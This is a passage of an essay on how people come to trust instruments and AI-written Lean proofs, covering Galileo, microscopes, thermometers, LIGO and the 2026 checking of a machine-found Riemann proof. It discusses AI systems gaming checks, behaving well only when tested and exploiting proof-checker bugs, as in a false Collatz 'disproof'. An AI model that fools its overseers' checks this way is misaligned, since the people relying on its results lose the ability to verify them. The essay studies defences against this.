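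New notation has often followed substantial work on the ideas it expresses. Newton had worked out most of his calculus by the end of the 1660s but began using dots only in the 1690s. Leibniz had studied sums and differences of sequences before he introduced his symbols in 1675. *The Values of Numbers* (2026) makes the same point about algebra, whose seventeenth-century founders drew on centuries of experiments by merchants and other practical mathematicians. Feynman is a partial exception because he used his diagrams before he could fully justify them, but he had years of experience with the theory and could compare his answers with known results.

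A notation works by leaving out details, so its inventor has to know which ones are safe to drop. Decimal numerals use the same ten digits for units, tens and millions, which is safe only because the same rules of arithmetic apply to all of them. Leibniz's fractions, such as dy/dx, don't show which variables are held fixed. This does no harm with one variable but causes mistakes with three.

When an AI system finds an argument that nobody understands, nobody can tell whether it is valid. People can study the argument until they understand it, which may take years, or they can ask the system to design notation for it. Letting the system design the notation carries limited risk in a proof assistant, because the kernel will still reject any invalid step. The system can introduce new definitions to shorten a proof, as researchers did by hand for Boolos's inference.

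Arguments in ordinary language have no equivalent of a proof assistant's kernel, the small program that checks each step of a proof. Suppose a system explains its plan for an electricity grid with a new kind of diagram that omits a rare way the grid can fail. Overseers who learned the subject from these diagrams might become quick and confident at checking plans without ever noticing the gap, so familiarity with the notation would make the problem worse. Before relying on such a tool, its designers could borrow Landy and Goldstone's method. They would give people the same arguments in the old notation and the new one, with known errors planted in some of them, and count how many errors people miss in each notation. Someone other than the AI system should choose the errors, and some should involve facts that the new notation cannot show.

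## How scientists came to trust telescopes, microscopes and thermometers

People can test a new notation by planting errors in an argument whose correct version they already know. When an instrument shows something nobody can see without it, as the first telescopes pointed at Jupiter did, people have no known answer to check it against. Scientists have often faced this problem and usually overcome it, so their methods are a good guide to how overseers might come to trust a tool whose results they can't check directly.

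### Galileo's telescope

In January 1610 Galileo Galilei, a professor of mathematics at Padua, pointed a 20-power telescope at Jupiter. He saw three small stars beside the planet, and a fourth six days later. They shifted from night to night but always stayed with Jupiter, so he concluded that they were moons. When he published this in March, hardly anyone else had a telescope good enough to show the moons.

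Anyone could easily test the telescope on Earth by looking at a distant building through it, noting a detail, and walking over to see whether it was there. According to *Reading through Galileo's telescope* (2009), when Galileo demonstrated the telescope outside Rome in April 1611, Julius Caesar Lagalla used it to read an inscription on the Lateran palace from at least two miles away, including the periods carved between the letters. Yet Lagalla disputed what the telescope showed on the Moon.

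There was some reason to doubt what Galileo's telescope showed in the sky. Most philosophers believed that the heavens were made of a different substance from the Earth, and nobody could go to the Moon to check what the telescope showed there. The mathematician Martin Horky reported that the telescope worked wonderfully on earthly objects but made some stars look double.

Magnus (2003), in *Success, Truth, and the Galilean Strategy*, examines an account by the philosopher Philip Kitcher of how Galileo dealt with such doubts. Kitcher turns Galileo's reasoning into a general argument, and Magnus adds the third step:

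1. An instrument gives correct answers wherever people can check it in some other way, right up to the blurry boundary where such checks run out.
2. The usual reasons for thinking that this boundary affects the instrument are mistaken.
3. There is also a positive reason to expect the instrument to work in the same way beyond the boundary. For example, it is the same piece of glass.
4. So people should believe what it shows beyond the boundary.

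For the first step, Galileo's supporters could point to details that anyone could see through the telescope but only sharp-eyed people could see without it. For the second, Galileo listed changes in the heavens, which were supposed to be unchanging.

Demonstrations were less effective. In April 1610 Galileo spent two nights in Bologna showing Jupiter to guests of Giovanni Antonio Magini, a jealous rival. The historian Albert Van Helden describes the visit in *The origins of the telescope* (van Helden, Dupré and colleagues, 2010). The telescope was hard to use, beginners needed more than a few minutes with it, and the guests saw no moons or claimed to have seen none. Magini called the moons an optical illusion, and his assistant Horky published an attack on Galileo.

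But Horky's attack contains good evidence for Galileo. Horky wrote that he had seen two tiny spots near Jupiter on April 24 and four on April 25, though he did not believe that they were moons. The historian Mario Biagioli points out in *Replication or Monopoly?* that Galileo's own notes record the same arrangements on those nights.

Early telescopes produced many false images, so two nights of observation could not have settled whether the spots were real. Galileo's book recorded their positions on 44 nights, and their regular motion was much harder to explain as a flaw in the glass. The Roman mathematician Luca Valerio argued that the same glass, pointed in the same way at the same planet, would not produce different patterns on different evenings. Galileo offered 10,000 scudi to anyone who could build a telescope that showed moons around one planet but not around others.

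Others also confirmed the moons with their own telescopes. Galileo feared that other astronomers would make the next discoveries before he did, so he sent good telescopes to princes and cardinals and gave astronomers very little help. The Venetian merchant Antonio Santini built a telescope himself and saw the moons by May. Johannes Kepler, whose request for a telescope Galileo had turned down, saw them that summer through one Galileo had sent to the Elector of Cologne. Thomas Harriot saw them in England in October.

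In Rome the senior Jesuit mathematician, Christoph Clavius, had said that Galileo must have put Jupiter's moons into the telescope. The Jesuits then obtained better instruments from Santini and their own workshop, watched for about two weeks, and confirmed the moons in December. Galileo's secrecy had accidentally strengthened the evidence, because it led others to use lenses he had not made, and a flaw in his own lenses could not explain what they saw.

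Historians disagree about the popular story that Galileo's opponents refused to look through his telescope. Van Helden accepts that the Padua philosopher Cesare Cremonini refused, because he thought an optical instrument had no bearing on cosmology. Biagioli agrees and adds that endorsing Jupiter's moons would have ruined the career of a teacher of Aristotle. Bede (2006), in *Who Refused to Look through Galileo's Telescope?*, argues that no one is known for certain to have refused. A mutual friend of Cremonini and Galileo reported in a letter that Cremonini complained of a headache from looking through "those glasses", which suggests that he had tried. Both accounts could be right, since he may have refused in 1610 and tried later.

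The story exaggerates the resistance Galileo met. Van Helden wrote in 1974, in a passage Biagioli quotes, that the time Galileo took "to convince all reasonable men was astonishingly short". It took about nine months, and for two of those Jupiter was too close to the Sun to observe.

### Hacking's argument about microscopes

An astronaut could in principle visit Jupiter's moons and see them directly, but nobody can shrink to the size of a cell. When Frege compared his logical notation to a microscope in 1879, he could take it for granted that microscopes worked. In 1981 the philosopher Ian Hacking asked what justifies that trust. His answer had three parts:

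1. **Intervention.** People learn to see through a microscope by doing things as well as by looking. A biologist who injects fluid into a cell can watch the needle go through the cell wall. An illusion would be unlikely to respond to the biologist's hand in just the way a real cell should.
2. **Agreement between different instruments.** An electron microscope shows small dots in blood platelets, and a fluorescence microscope shows dots in the same places. The first forms an image from electrons that pass through the specimen, the second from light that a dye gives off. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if two unrelated physical processes produced the same false pattern.
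3. **Grids of known design.** To find the same platelet in both microscopes, biologists mount specimens on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square. A technician draws the grid at a size anyone can see, shrinks it photographically and deposits metal along the lines. Under the microscope, the lines and letters are where the technician drew them.

Hacking later used intervention to argue that electrons are real. A physicist had told him about an experiment that changed the electric charge on a small ball of niobium by spraying it with electrons or positrons. In *Representing and Intervening*, he concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real".

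The main objection comes from Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher who thinks science does not require anyone to believe in things too small to see. People who see a tree reflected in water can also look at the tree and work out how the reflection relates to it. With a microscope they have only the image, so they have to assume that it relates to an object in the same way. Van Fraassen says a reasonable person may decline to make this assumption, though he does not call it irrational. The objection also applies to the grid, since nobody has seen with the naked eye that the shrinking process still works at that scale.

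Magnus answers with a series of progressively smaller grids, ranging from one that is plainly visible to one too small for the sharpest eyes to see. If the microscope accurately shows every grid that people can check, they have no particular reason to expect it to fail on the next one. Scientists can then use the optical microscope to check the electron microscope on objects that both can show.

This reply is good enough for most practical purposes. An overseer who has to accept or reject an answer can't wait for a proof that would satisfy van Fraassen. But a metal grid is much tougher than a cell. For years biologists described mesosomes, folded structures they saw inside bacteria under the electron microscope, before finding that the chemicals used to prepare the bacteria had created them. The microscope had shown the mesosomes accurately, so a grid test would not have revealed the problem.

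### Making a thermometer without a thermometer

People could begin by checking telescopes and microscopes against objects they could see, but touch is too crude and inconsistent to check a thermometer in the same way. In a passage reproduced in NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, the astronomer Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that each workman marked his thermometers by his own standard, "without any agreement or reference to one another".

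In *Inventing Temperature*, the philosopher Hasok Chang explains why thermometers were hard to calibrate. A thermometer needs fixed points, such as the boiling point of water, to give its marks a meaning. But checking that water always boils at the same temperature already requires a reliable thermometer. This was a practical problem, because water can get considerably hotter than its usual boiling point before it boils, depending on the vessel and on how much air the water contains.

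Scientists got around this by starting with a cruder instrument, a sealed tube of liquid with no numbers on it. Someone who puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then both in lukewarm water, will feel two different temperatures at once, but the tube gives a single reading. It also agrees with touch in clear cases, such as ice and fire, so people had good reason to trust it over touch where the two conflict. The tube can show whether a temperature stays constant, though not what the temperature is. In the 1770s a committee of the Royal Society concluded that the temperature of the steam above boiling water was steadier than that of the water, and recommended using steam to set the upper fixed point. Better fixed points led to better thermometers, which people then used to correct the fixed points, for instance by allowing for air pressure. Chang calls this process epistemic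 iteration.

There was still the question of what to do between the fixed points. Chang gives a table, reproduced by NYU, of thermometers that agree at 0 and 100 degrees. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. At most one can be right. Chang calls the difficulty of choosing between them the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "relating to laws"):

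1. People want to measure a quantity X, such as temperature, that they cannot observe directly.
2. They infer it from a quantity Y that they can observe, such as the height of a column of mercury.
3. The inference needs a law, X = f(Y).
4. To test the law, they would have to compare values of Y with values of X, but they have no values of X until they trust the law.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a test that does not require knowing X. Suppose that two thermometers of the same type give readings A₁ and A₂ in the same bath. If both are correct, then

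A₁ − A₂ = 0

whatever the true temperature is. So if the readings differ, at least one of the thermometers is wrong. Regnault built thermometers of each type with small variations and compared them. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* reports that at high temperatures, mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of one another.

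This test can rule out a thermometer but cannot prove one accurate, because all air thermometers might share the same error. Regnault did not show that air expands evenly with temperature, and his comparisons went up to only about 340°C, according to NYU. He did give scientists a good reason to prefer air thermometers to mercury ones, and a better instrument for making further corrections. Physicists later corrected the air thermometer using a theoretical definition of temperature proposed by William Thomson (Lord Kelvin).

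### The experimenters' regress

Scientists eventually came to trust all three instruments. The sociologist Harry Collins studied a case in which scientists at first disagreed about whether an instrument worked. In 1969 the American physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. His detectors were large aluminum bars that would vibrate very slightly when a wave passed. Other groups built detectors and found nothing, which could mean either that Weber was wrong or that their detectors were not good enough.

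Collins called the difficulty the experimenters' regress. Franklin (1999) summarizes it in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* as a circular definition, in which a correct outcome is one that a good apparatus produces, and a good apparatus is one that produces the correct outcome. Physicists could not know whether a good detector should find waves without knowing whether there were waves to find. Collins concluded that repeating the experiment could not settle the matter on its own, and that physicists settled it partly through agreement that came from outside the experiments.

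Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied that physicists had good experimental reasons for their verdict. One was calibration. When they fed electrical pulses of known strength into the bars, the critics' method of analysis detected the pulses better than Weber's did. Weber answered that real waves might have a different shape from the pulses. His objection resembles Lagalla's doubt about the Moon, since both men denied that success on a known case carries over to an unknown one. On a Cardiff University web page summarizing his work, Collins observes that Weber could have defended his claim for longer by rejecting calibration with electrical pulses altogether.

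Other evidence against Weber's claim did not depend on the pulses. He had reported signals that appeared simultaneously in his detector and another group's, but the two groups had recorded their times in different time zones, so he had matched data taken four hours apart. A real wave could not have produced those matches, so his method was evidently finding patterns in noise. Nautilus dates the consensus against his claim to 1975.

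Collins is right that no rule forced Weber to give up, and that physicists had to judge which tests were fair. Franklin better explains their judgments, because several separate lines of evidence pointed the same way. The experimenter's regress is most serious when the only test of an instrument is the disputed result.

Gravitational-wave physicists later planned for this problem. In 2010 a few members of the LIGO collaboration secretly added a false signal to the data. The rest of the team found it, analyzed it for months and drafted a paper before learning that it was a test. When LIGO detected a real wave in 2015, the physicists already had evidence that they would recognize one.

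### Computations that nobody can survey

The philosopher Paul Humphreys extended the question of trust from instruments to computer simulations. He called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know everything about it that matters for judging its result. A computer can carry out a billion operations in a second, and a person who checked one every second, without sleeping, would need about 32 years to check them all.

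Humphreys also defined a stronger kind, essential opacity, in which a person's nature makes it impossible for them to know everything relevant about a process. On the missing-tools view, much of the opacity of AI reasoning may be ordinary and reducible with better tools, while on the fixed-limits view some of it is essential.

Scientists can trust an instrument without knowing how it works. Galileo promised a book explaining the telescope and never published it, but astronomers accepted Jupiter's moons anyway. Still, trusting a computer requires more care than trusting a lens. A lens bends light in the same way wherever it points, and Magnus relies on this when he appeals to the sameness of the glass. A program can follow different instructions for different inputs, so a million correct results don't guarantee that the next will be correct.

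In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor made mistakes in division. Intel estimated that the chip got about one in nine billion random divisions wrong, so a test on a few thousand known answers would almost certainly have missed the fault. Nicely confirmed the fault by running the same calculation on other processors. Running a proof through independent proof checkers can expose a fault in one of them in the same way.

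### Four tests of an instrument

These cases suggest four tests that an overseer could apply to an AI system, or to a tool for checking one:

- **Known cases.** The overseer tries the instrument on questions with known answers, preferably without revealing which questions those are. The known cases should be as close as possible to the unknown ones, or the overseer will face Lagalla's doubt.
- **Independent instruments.** The overseer compares instruments that are unlikely to fail in the same way. Two language models trained on much the same text are less independent than an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope, even if different companies built them.
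- **Intervention.** The overseer changes something and sees whether the result changes as it should. If a model says that it rejected a loan because of the applicant's debts, removing the debts should change its decision. In interpretability, researchers make such changes inside the model.
- **Mutual correction.** When two imperfect standards disagree, the overseer looks for the cause and improves one or both, as scientists did with thermometers and boiling points. This takes many rounds, and it works only if people are willing to revise the standard they started with.

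All four tests assume that the object being observed does not adapt to the instrument. Galileo's observations did not affect the orbits of Jupiter's moons. The chemicals that created mesosomes did alter the bacteria, but not in a way that helped the bacteria pass the tests.

Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and fully cleaned the exhaust only during one. In ordinary driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. The laboratory instruments were accurate, and a second laboratory running the same test would have got the same misleading result. Researchers discovered the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on the road.

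An AI system could adapt in a similar way without anyone planning it, because training that rewards passing a check also rewards errors that the check misses. A system that can tell a test from real work may also behave well only during the test. Overseers can keep some checks out of training and make test questions look like ordinary work, but disguising a test gets harder as systems get better at recognizing tests.

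## How a proof too long to read is checked

Mathematicians came to trust proof assistants partly by testing them on cases they could judge in other ways, as astronomers did with the telescope. For about twenty years, the most famous successes of proof assistants were in checking theorems that already had a proof people believed. In November 2026, mathematicians had to rely on one to check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody had read.

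### Theorems that people already believed

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough for any map. Nobody noticed for ten years that he had overlooked some cases, and nobody repaired the proof until Appel and Haken did in 1976. Their proof raised new doubts because a computer had worked through about a billion cases, and programs often contain mistakes. People also found several small errors in the part meant for human readers, which had around 10,000 cases. A simpler proof in 1995 removed most of the doubt, but it still relied on programs written specially for it.

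*A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* describes a formal proof that Gonthier completed in 2005 using the proof assistant Coq (since renamed Rocq). The proof has about 60,000 lines and covers both the mathematics and the programs. To be sure that it proves the right theorem, a person has to read about 30 lines that define maps and colorings and 200 that define the real numbers. Gonthier wrote that people could read the rest "for insight or even entertainment", but could leave the checking to the computer.

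Thomas Hales wanted a formal proof of his own theorem. In 1998 he and Samuel Ferguson proved Kepler's conjecture, that no packing of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid arrangement grocers use for oranges. According to *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009), their proof consisted of a long text and three major pieces of computer code. After years of work, the referees said they were 99% certain it was correct. The proof did not appear in full until 2006.

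Hales had by then announced a project to have proof assistants check everything. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the project took about 20 person-years and produced about 500,000 lines. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) reports that a computer can check the main argument in about five hours, not counting three large calculations it depends on.

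AI systems have since taken over most of this labor. In September 2026 Anthropic released a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13.4 million lines of Lean that its AI had written in 11 days. Buzzard, who has a five-year grant for a related project, tried to compile it. Compiling a Lean proof means translating it into Lean's core language and passing each result to the kernel. His computer ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he saw it compile. Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The code compiled there, although Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that it took nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib.

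| Theorem | Proof written for people | Formal proof | Lines of formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-color theorem | 1976 | 2005 | about 60,000 |
| Kepler conjecture | 1998 | 2014 | about 500,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 1995 | 2026 | 13.4 million |
| Riemann hypothesis | none | 2026 | about 17 million |

The first three successes are weaker evidence for proof assistants than they may seem. Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was right, and a checker that accepted everything would have accepted all three. A checker must also reject false proofs, and in the summer of 2026 Lean's kernel accepted one.

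### The release of the Riemann proof

The zeros of the zeta function determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Some of them are at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the others have real part 1/2.

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude, as 175,187 modules (files of Lean code) with a short note. The note's timeline begins on October 6. Alpöge wrote that he had guided the search towards a promising analogy, but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and used mathematics in which he was not an expert. He released the proof only as Lean code because he thought it would be inappropriate to post a huge document that nobody could read. Landymore puts that document at about 60,000 pages.

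Simon, the Martian genius in Tymoczko's story, claimed to have verified his proofs, but Alpöge said he had not yet mastered the mathematics around his own. Mathematicians could therefore rely only on the code, not on an expert's word.

### Five checks

Buzzard had published a guide to this situation eight days earlier on his blog, Xena. In October OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code, and he wanted to explain what such code does and doesn't establish. He first asks whether the formal statement matches what people mean, then whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether the proof is valid or exploits a bug in Lean.

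Two mathematicians published detailed accounts of how they checked the Riemann proof: Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Both began by compiling the library. Sutherland finished compiling it on the day of the release, with no errors in any of the 175,187 modules.

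Compiling is a fairly weak test on its own, because Lean code can include programs that run while it compiles, and a malicious one could tamper with the results. Buzzard had compiled the Fermat proof in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because AI-written code could in theory also delete his files. Someone could also cheat by supplying an altered copy of Mathlib, so Sutherland confirmed that his 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official ones byte for byte.

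The second check was to list the axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone can add an axiom, so this code compiles:

```
import Mathlib

axiom shortcut : RiemannHypothesis
theorem riemann : RiemannHypothesis := shortcut

#print axioms riemann        -- the list includes "shortcut"
```

The last line lists every axiom that the theorem depends on, which exposes the trick. For Alpöge's theorems, the list contained only Lean's three standard axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat different descriptions of the same thing as equal, such as 1/2 and 2/4. `Classical.choice` provides an element of any nonempty collection.

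Then they had to make sure that the library proved the right statement. An author could define something much easier than the Riemann hypothesis and give it a similar name. To rule this out, mathematicians wrote a "challenge" file that uses nothing but Mathlib. In outline, it looks like this:

```
import Mathlib

theorem riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := sorry
```

The word `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Two independent programs then compared this statement, and the definitions behind it, with the theorem in Alpöge's library and confirmed that they were the same. The challenge file also contained four other theorems from the library, including a version of the hypothesis for a larger family of functions, and those matched too.

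For the fourth check, a program called `leanchecker` passed every compiled module through the kernel again. This replay catches anything that a malicious program has added to the compiled files without the kernel accepting it. The kernel accepted all 175,187 modules.

Finally, Sutherland gave the proof to checkers that other people had written. Most of them read an export, a data file of about 62 gigabytes that contains the whole proof but no executable code. Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust, accepted it in 27 minutes and 42 seconds using 80 threads (parallel streams of work). A newer checker, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads.

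A third checker, lean4lean, did not finish checking five modules because it reached its default step limit, but it accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of con-leche and its sister program con-ron returned no verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof. An overseer should treat such a result as neither a rejection nor an acceptance.

Rubinstein ran the same kinds of checks on servers at the University of Waterloo and found no errors. Nanoda accepted all 1,484,729 declarations (definitions, theorems and so on) on which the main theorems depend. On November 21, the day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. By then dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same export file.

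### How much reading the checkers saved

At ten seconds a line, a person would take about 47,000 hours, or 24 ordinary working years, to read the proof. Nanoda checked it in less than half an hour, about 100,000 times faster, partly because it ran 80 threads at once. The threads' combined running time was about 37 hours, roughly 1/1,300 of the reading time.

Even a reader who misjudged one line in a million would misjudge about 17 lines of this proof, and a single false step can invalidate it.

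Alpöge predicted in his note that others would simplify the argument enormously, "likely immediately". Five days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. It comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Rubinstein reports that six checkers accepted the compact edition in a five-hour run.

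At the same ten seconds a line, a person could read the compact edition in about five weeks. That pace is optimistic for such dense code, but the original proof was evidently far longer than it had to be, so its length was a poor guide to whether people could ever read a proof of the result. The formal checks also made it safe to shorten the proof so quickly, because nobody had to compare the two versions by hand.

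### What people still have to trust

The idea of relying on a small program to decide whether a proof is correct goes back to the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who began work on Automath, one of the first proof assistants, in the 1960s. *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019) quotes the de Bruijn criterion that a small checker should guarantee the correctness of all the mathematics in the system. HOL Light, one of the systems Hales used, has a checker, or kernel, of only several hundred lines.

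The criterion leaves open how the checker itself should be checked. *Formalizing Size-Optimal Sorting Networks* (2015) raises this question about a large computer search for the smallest possible networks for sorting a list. The researchers had recorded about 70 million witnesses in a 27-gigabyte file, and a separate program rechecked them in just over six hours. But people could also doubt that program, any program used to check it, and so on. The researchers therefore had Coq generate a new checker from a formal proof of the theory behind it. *Isabelle's Metalogic* (2021) does something similar for the proof assistant Isabelle and accepts that "one has to trust some theorem prover to start with".

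Anyone who relies on the checks of the Riemann proof trusts four things. The logic has to be consistent, because any statement can be proved from a contradiction. The checker has to apply the rules of that logic correctly. A compiler has to turn the checker's code into the right machine instructions, and the hardware has to carry them out.

Gonthier had a good answer to doubts about hardware and compilers. People use them for many other jobs, which probably tests them far more thoroughly than anyone tests the mind of a mathematician reviewing a manuscript. A fault in one machine is also unlikely to appear in the same place on dozens of others.

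On the logic, Hales cites Benjamin Werner, who showed in 1997 how to translate ordinary set theory into a type theory of the kind Lean uses, and how to translate a version of that type theory back into set theory with added axioms for certain very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore imply a contradiction in the extended set theory, which few mathematicians expect.

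The remaining item is the checker itself, and this is where things went wrong in 2026.

### The kernel bugs of 2026

On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, but it was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) explains that it exploited a programming mistake in Lean's kernel, not a flaw in Lean's logic. The developers had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the bug.

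Nanoda had accepted the disproof too. Kumar had used a week-old version with an unrelated bug, which its developers had since fixed. The false proof triggered both bugs. Kumar believes this was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of nanoda's bug.

The episode shows why independent checkers protect people better against accidents than against a deliberate search. Suppose that each of two checkers misses one false proof in a thousand, for unrelated reasons. The chance that an accidental error gets past both is

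1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

But someone who knows about both bugs can write a proof that exploits them together, and then this calculation no longer applies.

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, took the episode as evidence against the whole approach. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (July 30, 2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. Lean has to store complete proofs so that they can be rechecked, which he compared to driving everywhere with a spare car on a trailer, only to find that the spare doesn't start either when the car breaks down. He also blamed the design for the failure itself, because systems that store proofs this way seem to need much more in their kernels.

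De Moura's postmortem, two days later, contains a partial reply. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel for further mistakes. It found several, and Nanoda caught every one. An up-to-date second checker would therefore have stopped proofs that exploited these mistakes, although they were found by a deliberate search, not because a second checker exposed a false proof that someone had offered in good faith.

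Breitner writes that for many years people found very few serious bugs in Lean's checkers, until AI models became good at finding them. Some users began to worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. He considers this theoretical so far, because he has not seen an agent try it without being asked. His observation is only mildly reassuring, because one developer sees a small share of the agents at work, and a successful exploit would look like an ordinary proof until somebody found the bug.

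### Checkers that come with a proof

The Lean developers responded partly by encouraging more checkers. A public test site, the Lean Kernel Arena, now has 36, and its tests include the false proof from July. Users can recheck their work with the official kernel and four others by typing a single command (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

Adding checkers can't rule out a mistake that all of them share. *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (2025) calls the de Bruijn criterion a first step and argues that people should prove the kernel itself correct, as the Candle project had already done for HOL Light. Breitner set out to do this for Lean in the summer of 2026. Under his close supervision, Claude wrote a checker called con-leche and a formal proof that the checker can never accept a false result, provided that a version of set theory is consistent.

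In simplified form, the idea of the proof is as follows:

1. Interpret every Lean type as a set, and every object of that type as a member of the set. In Lean, a statement is also a type, and its proofs are the objects of that type.
2. A false statement, such as 0 = 1, has no proofs, so its set is empty.
3. Show that whenever con-leche accepts something as a proof of a statement, its interpretation really is a member of the statement's set.
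4. The empty set has no members, so con-leche can never accept a proof of 0 = 1.

People still have to assume that the set theory is consistent. They can't avoid assumptions of this kind altogether, because Gödel showed that no consistent theory strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

The official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche. This is less circular than it sounds, because a bug in the official kernel could make that proof worthless while con-leche might still work correctly. A false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have to get past con-leche's code too.

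De Moura points out that con-leche could still go wrong if the compiler that builds it has a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the Rust program, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The two programs depend on different compilers, which are very unlikely to contain the same bug. The extra safety does not make checking slower, since con-leche executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel on all of Mathlib.

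### Whether the proof is valid

The six checkers that accepted the compact edition of the Riemann proof provide roughly three separate lines of evidence. The first comes from the official kernel, a version of it with extra protection against memory errors, and Lean4lean, which closely follows the official kernel's design and had the same bug in July. The second comes from nanoda, and the third from con-leche and its translation, con-ron.

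Claude was also involved at nearly every stage. It helped find the proof, wrote con-leche and the proof that con-leche is sound, and, through the program Claude Code, ran the checks for both Sutherland and Rubinstein. An overseer would have good reason to worry about a shared blind spot if all the evidence had passed through Claude, but people wrote the official kernel and nanoda. Sutherland and Rubinstein also published what others need to repeat their work, including the exported proof and the scripts, and several people did repeat it.

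Repeating the full comparison takes a powerful computer with about 100 gigabytes of memory, according to Sutherland's instructions, and con-leche alone needs about 50. De Moura warns that the present method of running external checkers will not work for the largest new projects. One already has more than 50 million lines, and members of the Lean community are proposing libraries of over a billion. If only a few companies could afford to check such proofs, most people would again have to trust someone else's word that they are correct.

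That has not happened for the Riemann proof. If the proof were invalid, the official kernel, nanoda and con-leche would all have had to accept a false step, after their developers had spent the summer and fall looking for bugs. Kempe's proof was accepted for ten years after much weaker scrutiny. De Toffoli and Duede may be right that mathematicians should want more from a proof than assurance that it is valid, but the evidence that this one is valid is better than the evidence for most proofs that people have read. That evidence does not depend on trusting Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude to have reasoned correctly.

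This confidence applies only to the code. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) uses the example of OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow, which came with an ordinary text and a Lean proof.

The Lean proof does not follow the argument in the text, so Lean's acceptance of the proof gives no assurance that the text is right. An AI system translating an argument into Lean can change it until the kernel accepts the result. The same caution applies to the 60,000 pages that Alpöge held back and to newer attempts at explanation, such as the illustrated map in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Anyone who wants to rely on one of these accounts has to check it separately.

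## Whether the formal statement says what people mean

The Riemann proof was easier to judge because Mathlib already contained a human-reviewed statement of the hypothesis. For many other results, someone has to write the statement first, and no proof checker can verify that it expresses the intended result.

### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Even a one-line theorem is easy to get wrong. In the guide he published on Xena, Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles and looks right at first glance. Here it is in slightly different notation, followed by a correct version:

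```
import Mathlib

def fermatWrong : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

def fermatRight : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → 0 < a → 0 < b → 0 < c →
    a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

`Prop` marks a statement, `∀` means "for all", and `ℕ` stands for the natural numbers. In Lean the natural numbers start at 0, so the first version also covers the case where a, b and c are all 0. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still compiles, because compiling only shows that a statement is well-formed.

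A reader has to know some mathematics to tell which missing conditions matter. Without `0 < b`, the second version would be false, because 5³ + 0³ = 5³. It would still be correct without `0 < c`, because two positive numbers never add up to zero.

A statement can also be true but too weak to be useful. Suppose the author had added the condition `c < a`. Then aⁿ alone would be larger than cⁿ, the proof would take a line or two, and a careless reader could mistake the result for a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

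### Statements that run to thousands of lines

Stating Fermat's Last Theorem requires only whole numbers, but other mathematical statements involve objects that Mathlib does not yet define. One example is the Hodge conjecture, an unsolved problem about which features of a geometric space come from shapes that polynomial equations describe. According to Xena, a version proposed for Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib just to state the conjecture.

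The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, including 26 exceptional cases called the sporadic groups. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification that uses an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti. The file containing the formal statement imports over 250,000 lines of that library, and the statement's meaning depends on definitions in about 5,600 of them. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. Reading 5,600 lines at ten seconds each takes about 16 hours, but checking that the definitions describe the right groups takes much longer.

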